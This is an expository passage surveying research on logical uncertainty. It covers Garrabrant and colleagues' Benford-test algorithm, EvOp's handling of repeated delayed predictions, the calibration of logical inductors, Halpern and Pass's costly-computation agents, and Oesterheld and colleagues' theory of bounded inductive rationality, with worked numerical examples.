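The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues estimates a sentence's probability from a reference class, a set of similar sentences whose answers it can check. To assign a probability to sentence N, it tries every combination of three things:

1. a candidate probability P, chosen from 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1;
2. a program Y shorter than log N bits that accepts N, which serves as a challenge to P;
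3. a program X, with the same restrictions, which serves as the reference class.

For each combination, the algorithm goes through the numbers up to N that both X and Y accept, and tries to prove or disprove each sentence within T(N) steps. It stops at the first one it can't settle. If it has settled Q sentences and a share F of them are provable, the score is the larger of

K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)).

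The second expression is the bound for irreducible patterns, rearranged to show how large c would have to be. A low score therefore means the reference class is simple and the challenge Y does not yield a frequency far from P. For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. For each P, it then takes the highest of these scores over all challenges Y, and it returns the P for which this maximum is lowest.

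In the alternating sequence, suppose only two programs matter. One has 20 bits and accepts all the sentences, and the other has 25 bits and accepts the 1st, 3rd, 5th and so on, which are all true. The algorithm must assign a probability to a sentence that both programs accept, after settling 100 million of the true ones. If P is 1/2, the 25-bit program is a strong challenge. Every sentence it accepts is true, so F is 1 whichever reference class X the algorithm tries, and the score is 117. If P is 1, the algorithm can use the 25-bit program as the reference class, and the score is only 25.

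Several other values of P score 25, and the algorithm returns the smallest, about 0.915. It learns the alternation slowly, returning about 0.991 after ten billion settled sentences.

The proof that the algorithm passes the generalised test has two parts. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises its members.

- If P is the multiple of 1/N just below p, the algorithm can use Z as the reference class. By the definition of an irreducible pattern, no challenge Y can then raise the score above a constant C, which doesn't depend on N.
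- If P differs from p by at least some fixed amount, the algorithm can use Z as the challenge. A reference class X of C bits or more already scores at least C because of its length. Only finitely many programs are shorter than that. As N grows, the algorithm settles more of the sentences each one shares with Z, so √Q grows, and the score eventually reaches C for all of them.

The algorithm must therefore choose a value of P within any given distance of p once N is large enough, so its answers approach p.

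The algorithm's running time is at most proportional to T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). The factor N⁴ arises because there are about N candidate probabilities, fewer than N programs for each of X and Y, and up to N earlier sentences to check. Each check simulates a program for up to T(N) steps, which takes time of about T(N) × log T(N). If we number all strings over a 20-symbol alphabet in order of length, a string of ten symbols can have a number around 10¹³, and N⁴ is then about 10⁵². Garrabrant and colleagues accept that the algorithm is useless in practice, since they wanted only to show that some algorithm could pass the test.

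The theorem also puts no bound on how large N must be before the answers are good. Only two numbers in the table above have known first digits, and neither digit is 1. A person can answer 0.301 at once by choosing "powers of 3" as the reference class. The algorithm may find that class too, but the proof guarantees a good answer only in the limit.

### Links between sentences that the test doesn't cover

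The generalised test detects some links between computations. Suppose that for every n, programs Aₙ and Bₙ compute the same distant binary digit of pi. If ZFC can disprove each sentence "Aₙ and Bₙ disagree", these sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability 0. An algorithm that passes the test must give them probabilities that approach 0, whereas multiplying probabilities as if the two outputs were independent would give 0.5 every time.

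Such an algorithm must also learn from finished computations if Aₙ is fast enough to run within the time limit. A selection program can run each Aₙ and pick the cases where the result is "odd". The statement "Bₙ returns odd" is true in all those cases, so the probability the algorithm gives it must approach 1, even if Bₙ is much too slow to run.

These guarantees hold only in the limit, over infinite families of sentences. For a single pair of programs, the test allows any probabilities. It also doesn't constrain a family that contains no irreducible pattern. Suppose the share of the programs Aₙ that return "odd" swings between 40% and 60% over longer and longer stretches, and no quick selection settles at any frequency. An algorithm could then give both "Aₙ returns odd" and "Aₙ returns even" a probability of 0.9 and still pass. A bettor could sell it a $1 ticket on each sentence, for $1.80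 in total, and pay out only $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that, unlike Demski's and Christiano's, it does not try to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit. Their algorithm gives each sentence a single probability, so it never returns to a sentence with more computing time. The 2015 version works around this by adding pairs of negations, as in "not not X" and "not not not not X". Each longer sentence has the same meaning but a higher number N, so the algorithm spends more time on it. The probabilities along this chain approach 1 if ZFC proves X and 0 if ZFC disproves it. If ZFC does neither, Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether the probabilities converge. They left open whether any method could pass the generalised test and also converge to coherent probabilities.

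*Benford Test with Gaps* considers sequences that include some sentences nobody can prove or disprove. Its author knew of no algorithm that passed this version of the test, and proved that none could have a similar but stronger property.

*Inductive Coherence* addresses the logical links that the Benford test leaves out. Its method produces a new set of probabilities at each stage n. Suppose three efficiently computable sequences of sentences (a program can write out the nth member in time polynomial in n) provably contain exactly one true sentence at each position. The sum of the probabilities that the method gives to the nth members at stage n must then approach 1. The probability of a contradiction must approach 0, and one further condition covers sequences in which each sentence implies the next.

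These conditions are enough to make the probabilities of equivalent sentences converge. Let X be "Aₙ returns odd" and Y be "Bₙ returns odd", with a proof for each n that X and Y are equivalent. Exactly one of X, not-X and a contradiction is true, and so is exactly one of Y, not-X and a contradiction. The probabilities in each set therefore add up to nearly 1, and subtracting one total from the other shows that the probabilities of X and Y must approach each other. This holds even if the proofs of equivalence grow too quickly for the method to find them in time.

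A modified version of Demski's method achieves this. It draws random programs instead of random sentences. A single short program can write out "Aₙ and Bₙ agree" for every n, so adding its output to a random theory links all the pairs at once. Running the method exactly would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives an approximation that searches for contradictions for a limited time, as Demski's did.

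An inductively coherent method is not guaranteed to learn frequencies. *Inductive Coherence* gives the example of a sequence of computations that return 1 on a tenth of their inputs, where no fast algorithm predicts better than always answering 0.1. The generalised Benford test is designed for sequences like this, but there is no reason to expect such a method to settle on 0.1.

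## Repeated outputs and late answers, 2016

The Benford test uses the share of similar sentences that turn out true as its standard. This share can mislead when many of the sentences depend on the same answer, because one lucky guess then counts many times. The problem is worse if the reasoner must make all the predictions before it learns any of the results.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies how a learner could predict computations too large to run yet by observing the results of smaller ones. For example, a learner might see where a ball comes to rest in many small physics simulations, then predict where it will stop in a large one. By the time anyone can run the large simulation, the learner is already predicting much larger ones, so the answers arrive later and later.

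No learner can predict every sequence of computations, such as the list of which computer programs eventually halt. But a good learner should assign a probability of about 10% to the 10ⁿth digit of pi being a 7 until it can compute the digit. It should still do well on the digits if they are interleaved with the halting questions. Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the computations with random events to avoid defining the "correct" probability for a digit that the learner hasn't computed yet.

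### The repeated coins

Their main example uses a series of fair coins, each flipped once. The learner predicts the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and the kth 10^(k−1) times. It sees how a coin landed only after making all its predictions about that coin.

Each prediction is a probability p of heads. The loss is the squared error, (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. The expected loss for a fair coin is

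½(1 − p)² + ½p² = ¼ + (p − ½)².

The expected loss is smallest when p is 0.5, and the loss is then 1/4 whichever way the coin lands. Earlier coins give no information about the current one, so no forecaster can expect to do better than saying 0.5 every time.

A forecaster that always gives heads a probability of 1, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a gambler, loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails. Its expected loss is 1/2 per prediction, twice that of the constant 0.5. But its total loss can still be lower, as in this series of five coins:

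| Coin | Result | Predictions so far | Total loss, always 0.5 | Total loss, always heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | Tails | 11 | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | Tails | 111 | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | Heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 | Tails | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

The gambler is wrong about the first three coins, then takes the lead by being right about the fourth. The latest run always makes up at least nine tenths of the predictions so far, so the gambler leads at the end of every run of heads and trails at the end of every run of tails.

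With a million separate coins, luck would hardly matter. The gambler would lose about 500,000, give or take 500, and the constant forecaster would lose exactly 250,000. With a single coin predicted a million times, the gambler has a 50% chance of losing nothing. A million copies of one output are one trial, and anyone who scores them as a million trials will mistake a lucky guess for overwhelming evidence of skill. This is the same mistake as spurious independence, but here it affects the record used to judge a forecaster as well as the forecaster's own probabilities.

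### Regret against the luckier gambler

Researchers who study this kind of learning usually measure a forecaster's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best forecaster on some list. They want the average regret per prediction to approach zero. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that no forecaster can achieve this with the repeated coins if the list includes both a forecaster that always predicts heads and one that always predicts tails.

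At the end of any run, one of the two gamblers has been right about at least nine tenths of all n predictions, so its total loss is at most n/10. Every forecaster has an expected loss of at least n/4, because it predicts each coin without knowing how that coin landed. Its expected regret is therefore at least n/4 − n/10, or 0.15n. This bound holds at the end of every run, so the average regret per prediction can't approach zero.

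A learner that chooses forecasters by their total loss will do badly here. The gambler that called the latest coin correctly always has the lowest total, so the learner will copy it and predict that the next coin will land the same way as the last. That raises the learner's expected loss from 1/4 to 1/2 per prediction. Mixing the forecasters doesn't help much. A standard method gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total loss. After the fourth coin in the table, the total loss of "always heads" is nearly 167 lower than the constant forecaster's, so with weights of e^(−loss) that gambler gets almost all the weight.

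Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, collected expert opinions on an earlier version of the paper in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One reviewer disagreed with the argument, believing that the constant forecaster's expected regret does vanish, so the usual definition could stay. Whether it vanishes depends on when we choose the rival. If we choose a gambler before the flips, its expected loss is n/2, and the constant forecaster has no expected regret. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' definition, we choose the best rival after the flips, and the expected regret is at least 0.15n.

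The reviewer's version is a reasonable way to show that 0.5 is a good forecast, but a learner can't use it to discover that. The learner sees only one series of results and would need to know the coins' probabilities to calculate anyone's expected loss.

### Why giving later predictions less weight fails

One possible fix is to shrink the learner's adjustments over time. Suppose the loss on the nth prediction gets a weight of 1/(10n). The run from prediction 112 to prediction 1,111 then has a total weight of about ln(10)/10, or 0.23, and so does every later run. Each coin now counts about equally, so a gambler can't make up for many wrong guesses with a single right one.

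This works only because the weights happen to suit the lengths of the runs. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a second environment, in which the learner must predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times. With the same weights, the total for the kth run is about

(1/10) × (10^k − 10^(k−1)) × ln 10 ≈ 0.207 × 10^k.

Each run again counts ten times as much as the one before, so the gamblers' totals swing as much as they did at first. Weights of 1/(n ln n) would balance these runs but fail on even longer ones. Choosing the right weights requires knowing how the outputs repeat, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider this equivalent to building in the optimal forecaster from the start.

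Long delays alone don't cause the problem. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), Joulani, György and Szepesvári showed that if delays are independent draws from one distribution with a finite average, they increase the bound on regret by only a factor of log n, even though individual delays can be arbitrarily long. *Online Nonsubmodular Minimization with Delayed Costs* (2022) allows delays to grow without limit, but only more slowly than time raised to some power less than 1. With the repeated coins, the learner waits 1,000 steps for the answer to prediction 112, and the delay for the first prediction in each later run is also about nine times its position.

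Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that most earlier work assumed bounded delays. Another reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection objected that some results, including Joulani and colleagues', require only that delays grow more slowly than time. Later work, such as *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2022), extended a range of existing results to potentially unbounded delays.

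The gamblers benefit from delay and repetition together. If the learner saw the result of each coin flip after first predicting it, it could get the rest of the run right. If each run used many different coins, the gamblers' luck would average out.

### How EvOp compares forecasters

Garrabrant and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called EvOp, short for "eventually optimal". It compares forecasters two at a time, using only some of their predictions:

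1. Find a prediction on which the two forecasters differ by more than a threshold 1/m.
2. Wait until the outcome is known, and record the difference between their losses.
3. Find their next disagreement after that point, and repeat.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a series of predictions independent if the learner knows the answer to each one before making the next. This differs from the usual meaning of independence in probability, but it stops the learner from getting separate credit for many predictions that all depend on one unknown answer.

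With the repeated coins, EvOp uses one prediction from each run. Compared with a constant prediction of 0.5, the "always heads" gambler loses 0.75 more when a coin lands tails and 0.25 less when it lands heads, so it falls behind by an average of 0.25 per coin. After 100 coins, it will have caught up only if at least 75 landed heads, and the probability of that is less than one in a million.

EvOp turns these comparisons into scores, where lower is better. For squared error, the score of forecaster i against forecaster j is the sum, over all their comparisons, of

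(loss of i) − (loss of j) − ε/m²,

where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The last term slightly favours i, so a rival that takes longer to prove itself needs a larger lead. It doesn't protect a bad forecaster. If i keeps differing from an optimal forecaster by more than 1/m, its expected extra loss is more than 1/m² each time, which outweighs ε/m². With m = 3 and ε = 0.5, the gambler's score against the constant forecaster rises by an average of 0.19 per coin, while the constant forecaster's score against the gambler falls by 0.31.

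The list of forecasters may be infinite, which creates another problem. Among infinitely many rivals, some will beat even an optimal forecaster by a wide margin through luck. EvOp therefore numbers the forecasters and gives forecaster i an overall score equal to the highest value, over all j and m, of

i − j − m + (score of i against j with threshold 1/m).

The algorithm then copies the prediction of whichever forecaster has the lowest overall score. Subtracting j and m handicaps rivals that come late in the list or rely on small disagreements. The chance that a rival ever gains a given lead over an optimal forecaster shrinks exponentially with the lead's size. With the handicaps, the chances for all the rivals add up to a finite total, which approaches zero as the required lead grows. The optimal forecaster's overall score therefore stays bounded with probability 1, while the score of any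 forecaster that keeps disagreeing with it by a fixed amount grows without limit.

### What EvOp guarantees, and how slowly

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if the list contains an optimal forecaster for some subsequence, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's predictions. A forecaster is optimal if it minimizes its expected loss given everything observed so far, and if the learner eventually sees the outcome of everything it predicts. Forecasters may abstain, so a forecaster can be optimal for one kind of computation without making predictions about others.

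The theorem gives no guarantee if the best forecaster on the list is good but not optimal. For the repeated coins, a list might contain a forecaster that always predicts 0.49 and many worse ones, but none that always predicts 0.5. EvOp might then fail to settle on 0.49. Garrabrant and colleagues left this case to future work.

Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought that most of the result came from assuming an optimal forecaster. One wrote that this amounts to assuming that a predictor that does well on short computations also does well on long ones, which is much of what the theory needed to explain. Another found it almost self-defeating to use unlimited computing power on a question that arises from having too little. That reviewer also found gaps in the proofs and suspected that they could be fixed with considerable effort. The later version of the paper handles one of these gaps as the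 reviewer suggested.

EvOp is also extremely slow because it ignores nearly all the available data. By the time it has made 100 comparisons with the repeated coins, it has made more than 10^99 predictions.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a general bound on how long EvOp needs when a finite list of forecasters always make predictions and never stop disagreeing. Let g(t) be a time by which the learner has the answer to prediction t, and let h(t) be a time by which every rival has disagreed with the optimal forecaster again after time t. The bound comes from starting at 1 and repeatedly applying g and then h. The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the acceptable chance of failure, but each repetition can increase the time enormously. If the answer to prediction t arrives at step 2^t and the forecasters always disagree, the comparisons take place at about steps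 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The next is at step 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling these bounds "weak" is "an understatement". If some of the computations never finish, g is infinite and there is no bound.

### From coins back to computations

The same problem could arise with ordinary deterministic computations. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a chaotic component that appears in more places as a physics simulation grows. If no forecaster can predict the component, some may still gamble on it and do very well or very badly in thousands of correlated places at once.

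Garrabrant and colleagues expected EvOp's method to work here too, but their proof needs a sequence that is random in some suitable sense. The mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined a fixed sequence as random if it has every computably checkable property that random sequences have with probability 1. EvOp's theorem applies to such sequences, but this doesn't help with predicting computations, because no computable forecaster can do better than 50% on these sequences. The theory needs a definition for sequences that look random only to fast forecasters, and they did not know of a satisfactory one.

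EvOp also isn't known to respect logical links. The probabilities it gives to "this program outputs 1" and "this program does not output 1" might not add up to 1.

### Clusters of sentences about pi

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues build a deterministic version of the repeated coins from clusters of equivalent sentences. The first sentence is the claim that a certain digit of pi is even. The next ten are equivalent to the claim that a later digit is even, the next 100 to the same claim about a still later digit, and so on. The kth cluster uses the digit at position Ack(k, k), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast.

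With the usual definition of that function, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61. The digits of pi at those positions after the decimal point are 1, 6 and 5. The first sentence is therefore false, the next ten are true, and the next 100 are false. The share of true sentences is 91% after the second cluster and 9% after the third. The position for the fourth cluster is far too large to write out.

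A reasoner who can't predict these distant digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. Logical inductors, meaning reasoners that meet the logical induction criterion, eventually do, by a theorem in the same paper. But the reasoner's record will usually look badly calibrated. The tenth cluster contains a billion sentences. If they are all true, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true when the cluster ends. If the sentences in the eleventh cluster are then all false, at most 10% are true when that one ends. The reasoner looks well calibrated only on the rare days when the share of true sentences passes through 50%.

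This doesn't contradict Dawid's calibration theorem, which assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In a cluster, the reasoner makes every prediction before it learns the answer, and its errors are all +0.5 or all −0.5, so they don't cancel.

One correction is to score the reasoner on conditional probabilities instead. This would count each cluster roughly once, because the other sentences in a cluster should have a probability close to 1 once we assume that the first is true. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this is of limited use because people usually want the marginal probability of a sentence, such as the chance that a particular program returns 17. To calculate it from conditional probabilities, the reasoner must consider every combination of true and false for the earlier sentences. There are 2^(n−1) combinations before the nth sentence,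 and small errors in so many terms can make the answer useless.

For the first sentence of the fourth cluster, n is 112 and there are 2^111 combinations, or about 2.6 × 10^33. Only eight of them are logically possible, because the 111 earlier sentences depend on three digits. A reasoner could ignore the rest only if it already knew which sentences are linked. When the sentences are unpredictable, the probability of each history also shrinks towards zero, so the reasoner's probabilities conditional on that history may not be reasonable.

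Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove more limited results about the calibration of logical inductors. Suppose a logical inductor gives sentences a probability of about 80% infinitely often. If the share of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often, but it may be far from 80% in between.

Testing fewer predictions, as EvOp does, can rule out lasting bias on a swinging sequence. If a fast program can work out the answer to each selected sentence before the next selected prediction is due, the inductor's average error on those sentences approaches zero. Selecting one sentence from each cluster is too frequent to meet this condition, because computing a cluster's digit takes far longer than the cluster lasts. The tester therefore has to skip a huge number of later clusters before selecting another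 sentence.

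## Agents that must act before a computation finishes, 2010 to the present

The logical induction criterion requires that no fast betting strategy can win unlimited money from a reasoner's prices while risking only a limited loss. An agent that must bet by a deadline also has to decide how long to keep computing and what to do with the probabilities it has when time runs out. In 2010 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass began to model this decision for players in a game, in work that became *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014).

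### Paying for computation

Halpern and Pass (2011) applied the model to a single agent in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. The agent chooses a program that reads the agent's information and outputs an action. The agent's utility depends on the action and on the program's complexity, which can represent running time, memory use or the difficulty of thinking of the program.

In the main example, the agent receives a whole number below 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, and must answer "prime", "not prime" or "pass". It earns 10 points for a correct answer and 1 for a pass, but loses 10 if its program takes more than 2^20 steps (about a million). Suppose a wrong answer also loses 10 points, to match an informal version of the example in which the agent wins or loses $1,000.

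About 3.75% of the numbers below 2^40 are prime. If every number is equally likely, a program that ignores its input and always answers "not prime" earns 9.25 points on average. Learning of a fast program that is always right would raise the agent's earnings to 10, so that information is worth only 0.75 points. If primes and non-primes are equally likely and the agent knows no useful quick test, guessing earns nothing on average, so the agent should pass and earn 1 point. The same information is then worth 9 points.

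An agent that obeys the standard axioms can't be unsure whether a number is prime, so Halpern and Pass allow "impossible" states of the world, in which a composite number counts as prime or a program stops after the wrong number of steps. The agent spreads its probability over these states. If it is two-thirds sure that a program will meet the deadline, the states in which the program does so have a total probability of 2/3. The expected utility of a program M is then the sum, over every state s and input t, of

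P(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, complexity of M),

where u is the utility and the output and complexity are those that M has in state s on input t.

### Whether these agents confuse uncertainty with randomness

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. One is predicting what reasoners with limited computing power will do. Critch and Krueger argue that earlier models tend to assume a reasoner will "implicitly conflate uncertainty with randomness". They quote Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who admitted in 1991 that their own theory treated computations "as if they were stochastic experiments". They also note that Halpern and Pass still have the agent assign probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations, and they cite a later account of that model,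 *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013).

Assigning a probability to a deterministic output can be reasonable, but treating linked outputs as independent coin flips is a mistake. Whether the criticism is fair therefore depends on whether the agent's prior, the probability distribution it starts with, can represent links between outputs.

In Halpern and Pass's model, a single state fixes the output and running time of every program the agent might choose, so the prior is a joint distribution over all those outputs. If programs A and B compute the same digit of pi, a modeller can choose either a prior that treats their outputs as independent coin flips or one that gives disagreement zero probability.

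The choice affects how many points the agent will give up to compute. Suppose A finishes before the deadline, B doesn't, and the agent must predict what B returns or pass. As before, it earns 10 points for a correct prediction, loses 10 for a wrong one and earns 1 for passing.

| Agent's prior | Chance that B matches A | Best expected score without A's output | Best expected score with A's output | Value of A's output |
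|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are independent | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% chance that they must agree, otherwise independent | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| They must agree | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

An agent with the independent prior would pay nothing to run A, even though A's output would give it the answer.

One of Halpern and Pass's own calculations relies on links between a program's answers. Their agent gives some probability to the program being "good", meaning that it answers correctly on every input. If the agent instead gave each answer an independent 99% chance of being correct, the program would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting a thousand inputs right. An agent that considers a good program a serious possibility must therefore have a prior in which the answers are strongly dependent.

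So the fault that Critch and Krueger describe comes from a modeller's choice of an independent prior, which the formalism neither requires nor discourages. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent has a probability for events such as "this program will halt in 10,000 steps", and they acknowledge that calculating such probabilities also takes computation. They suggest that an agent might start with a set of probabilities and narrow it over time, but leave this for later work.

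A fully independent prior also prevents the agent from learning about the link from earlier pairs of programs. An agent that instead starts with a 1% probability that every pair agrees, and otherwise treats the outputs as independent fair coin flips, will raise that probability to 91% after seeing ten pairs agree.

Halpern and Pass assume independence in their explanation of why people give too much weight to first impressions. An agent must guess an unknown bit and can pay to read signals, each of which matches the bit with some fixed probability, independently of the others. Because reading is costly, the agent stops after some number of signals and ignores the rest. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time and costs 0.02 to read, and a correct guess pays 1. An agent that decides in advance how many to read should read five and follow the majority, for an expected profit of 0.74. But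 if the five signals are news reports copied from one source, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the expected profit falls to 0.60, less than the 0.68 from reading just one report.

Halpern and Pass considered only single decisions, but Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that chooses repeatedly and has very little memory. In each round it can play safe for a payoff of 0, or take a risk that pays 1 if a hidden state of the world is good and −1 if it is bad. The state changes with probability 0.001 per round and is good half the time, so an agent that judges every risk by the long-run average expects an average payoff of 0 from taking it. But neighbouring rounds usually share a state, and the agent receives a signal about the state whenever it takes the risk. In simulations, an agent with only five memory states earned more than 0.4 per round, compared with the 0.5 it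 could earn if it always knew the hidden state.

### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also studies repeated choices, but its agent needs no prior. The paper starts with a choice between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi. Standard decision theory requires the agent to compute the digit first, the demand Savage complained about. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems rational.

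Their theory requires the agent to choose well in the long run over an endless series of decisions, so it doesn't settle this single choice. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and states an estimate of its reward, a number from 0 to 1. It then learns the reward of the option it picked, but not what the other options would have given.

The agent's competitors are hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent must meet two conditions relative to a chosen class of hypotheses, such as all those that run within a certain time limit:

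1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all its tests, of the reward minus the promise, and at the rounds where the agent rejects the higher promise this record must fall towards minus infinity.

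The agent therefore has to test a hypothesis infinitely often only if the hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects. It can ignore a hypothesis that recommends a poor option and accurately predicts a low reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues use bets about pi to show how the conditions work together. In round t, the agent can take the 2^t-th binary digit of pi or a sure payoff x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always takes the sure payoff and promises x. Its record is 0 on any set of tests, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always takes the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis earns more than it promises on average and its record rises, so the agent's estimate must also approach or exceed 1/2.

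Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least the larger of x and 1/2 on average. To do this, it must take the digit in nearly all rounds where x is below 1/2 and the sure payoff x in nearly all rounds where x is above 1/2. For example, if x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent averages 0.55 per round, compared with 0.5 for always taking the digit and 0.45 for always taking x.

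### An agent that values every bet at its average

Suppose the outputs on offer are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the sure payoff is always 0.6. An agent that values every output at the average of 0.5 takes the sure payoff each time and earns 0.6 per round. Because it sees only the rewards of options it takes, it never learns that it could earn more by taking the outputs that equal 1.

A very simple hypothesis does better by taking the output in odd rounds, where it promises 1, and the sure payoff in even rounds, where it promises 0.6. It would keep every promise, so its record can't fall below 0. But the agent rejects it in every odd round, even though it promises more than the agent's estimate of 0.6, and this violates the coverage condition. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent meeting both conditions earns, in the long run, at least the average payoff that an efficient program can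 guarantee in this way. Here that average is 0.8, so the agent with the fixed valuation loses about 200 points over 1,000 rounds.

The same two conditions rule out treating linked programs as independent when an agent bets on them. An agent would make this mistake if, in each round, two new programs computed the same digit and the agent bet on their outputs as if they were separate coin flips.

- If the agent can bet 1 point on "they disagree" or take a sure 0.4, it chooses the bet because it expects 0.5. It always receives 0, so it overestimates in every round.
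- If it can bet on "they agree" or take a sure 0.6, it takes the 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 1 would never break its promise, so the agent fails the coverage condition.

The agent doesn't need a proof of the link to avoid these errors in the long run, because the hypothesis "always bet that they agree" is enough. But neither condition applies to a pair of programs that the agent encounters only once.

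Promises are necessary because an agent that compares hypotheses only by their average rewards can be misled by which rounds it tests them in. Suppose the agent's reward is the number it picks. In some rounds it can pick 0.2 or 0.4, and in others 0.6 or 0.9. It tests the policy "take the largest" only in the first kind of round, earning 0.4, and "take the smallest" only in the second kind, earning 0.6. The worse policy then looks better. If "take the largest" promises 0.4 in the first kind of round and 0.9 in the second, its promises are always accurate, and the agent can't reject it indefinitely.

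### An auction that meets the conditions

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much loses money and can no longer bid high.

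Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, so that a run of bad luck can't exclude it forever. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the amount given out per round shrinks to zero. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance across all hypotheses, which is less than 24 after a million rounds.

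With this allowance, a hypothesis may go untested for a very long time. If the tenth hypothesis never won an auction, it would need about 10^43 rounds to accumulate enough to bid 1. Dividing by the square root of n instead of n reduces this to about 2,600 rounds, but raises the bound on average overestimation after a million rounds from 0.00002 to 0.003.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If a hypothesis could run the agent's program within the time limit, it could recommend an option other than the agent's choice in every round and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, and so couldn't cover it. Such a hypothesis resembles the adversary that defeats any deterministic forecaster by computing its forecast first.

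### Random and pseudorandom lotteries

A lottery in this theory is an option with a known expected payoff, such as 0.5 for a fair coin that pays 1 on heads. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if every round includes an independent lottery whose expected payoff an efficient program can calculate, then with probability 1 the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those expected payoffs.

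Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for deterministic payoffs that only look random. The payoffs must pass a test like von Mises's, but with a limit on running time, so that no selection rule the agent could compute picks out an infinite set of rounds whose average payoff differs from the stated one. Another version, which uses Ville's martingales, shows that if no fast betting strategy can make unlimited money on a sequence of payoffs of 0 or 1 at even odds, the agent earns at least 1/2 per round. Because of these theorems, they describe their agents as learning to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward. An agent may still earn more if the other options are better.

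The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the lottery with a promised payoff slightly below its average, such as 0.49 for an average of 0.5. If the payoffs were fair coin flips, the hypothesis's record (total payoff minus total promised) would be about +100 after 10,000 tests, give or take 50. Pseudorandom payoffs must also average 0.5 on those tests, because the agent can compute the rule it uses to choose when to test. The record therefore keeps growing in the long run, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times.

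The payoffs must look random to the agent, not only to the hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses are too slow to predict the binary digits of pi but the agent can compute them, and in each round the agent can take either a digit or a sure 0.3 as its payoff. The agent could take the digit only in rare rounds when it knows the digit is 0. Every hypothesis that recommends digits and promises more than 0.3 would then fail whenever it was tested. The agent would meet both conditions while averaging only 0.3 per round, even though the digits average 0.5.

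### How the demands differ from logical induction

Both theories compare a reasoner with a class of fast strategies and give guarantees only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem. Critch and Krueger make a related complaint that the theory of logical inductors gives no useful estimate of how much computation they need for a task.

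A logical inductor must set prices for many sentences at once, and in the limit its prices for "both odd", "both even" and "they disagree" must be consistent with each other. The agent in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory states only one number per round, an estimate of its own reward. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would also make the agent's beliefs coherent. The existing conditions protect the agent from repeated Dutch books. If it can always decline a bet and keep 0.5, its long-run average reward is at least 0.5, so it can't keep accepting bets that leave it with 0.4.

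A logical inductor can wait a very long time for a proof, but Oesterheld and colleagues' agent receives its reward before the next round. Their setting therefore avoids the late answers that made the repeated coins difficult for a learner. In their example with the 2^t-th digit of pi, somebody would have to look up a digit at a position of about 10^30 to settle the bet in round 100.

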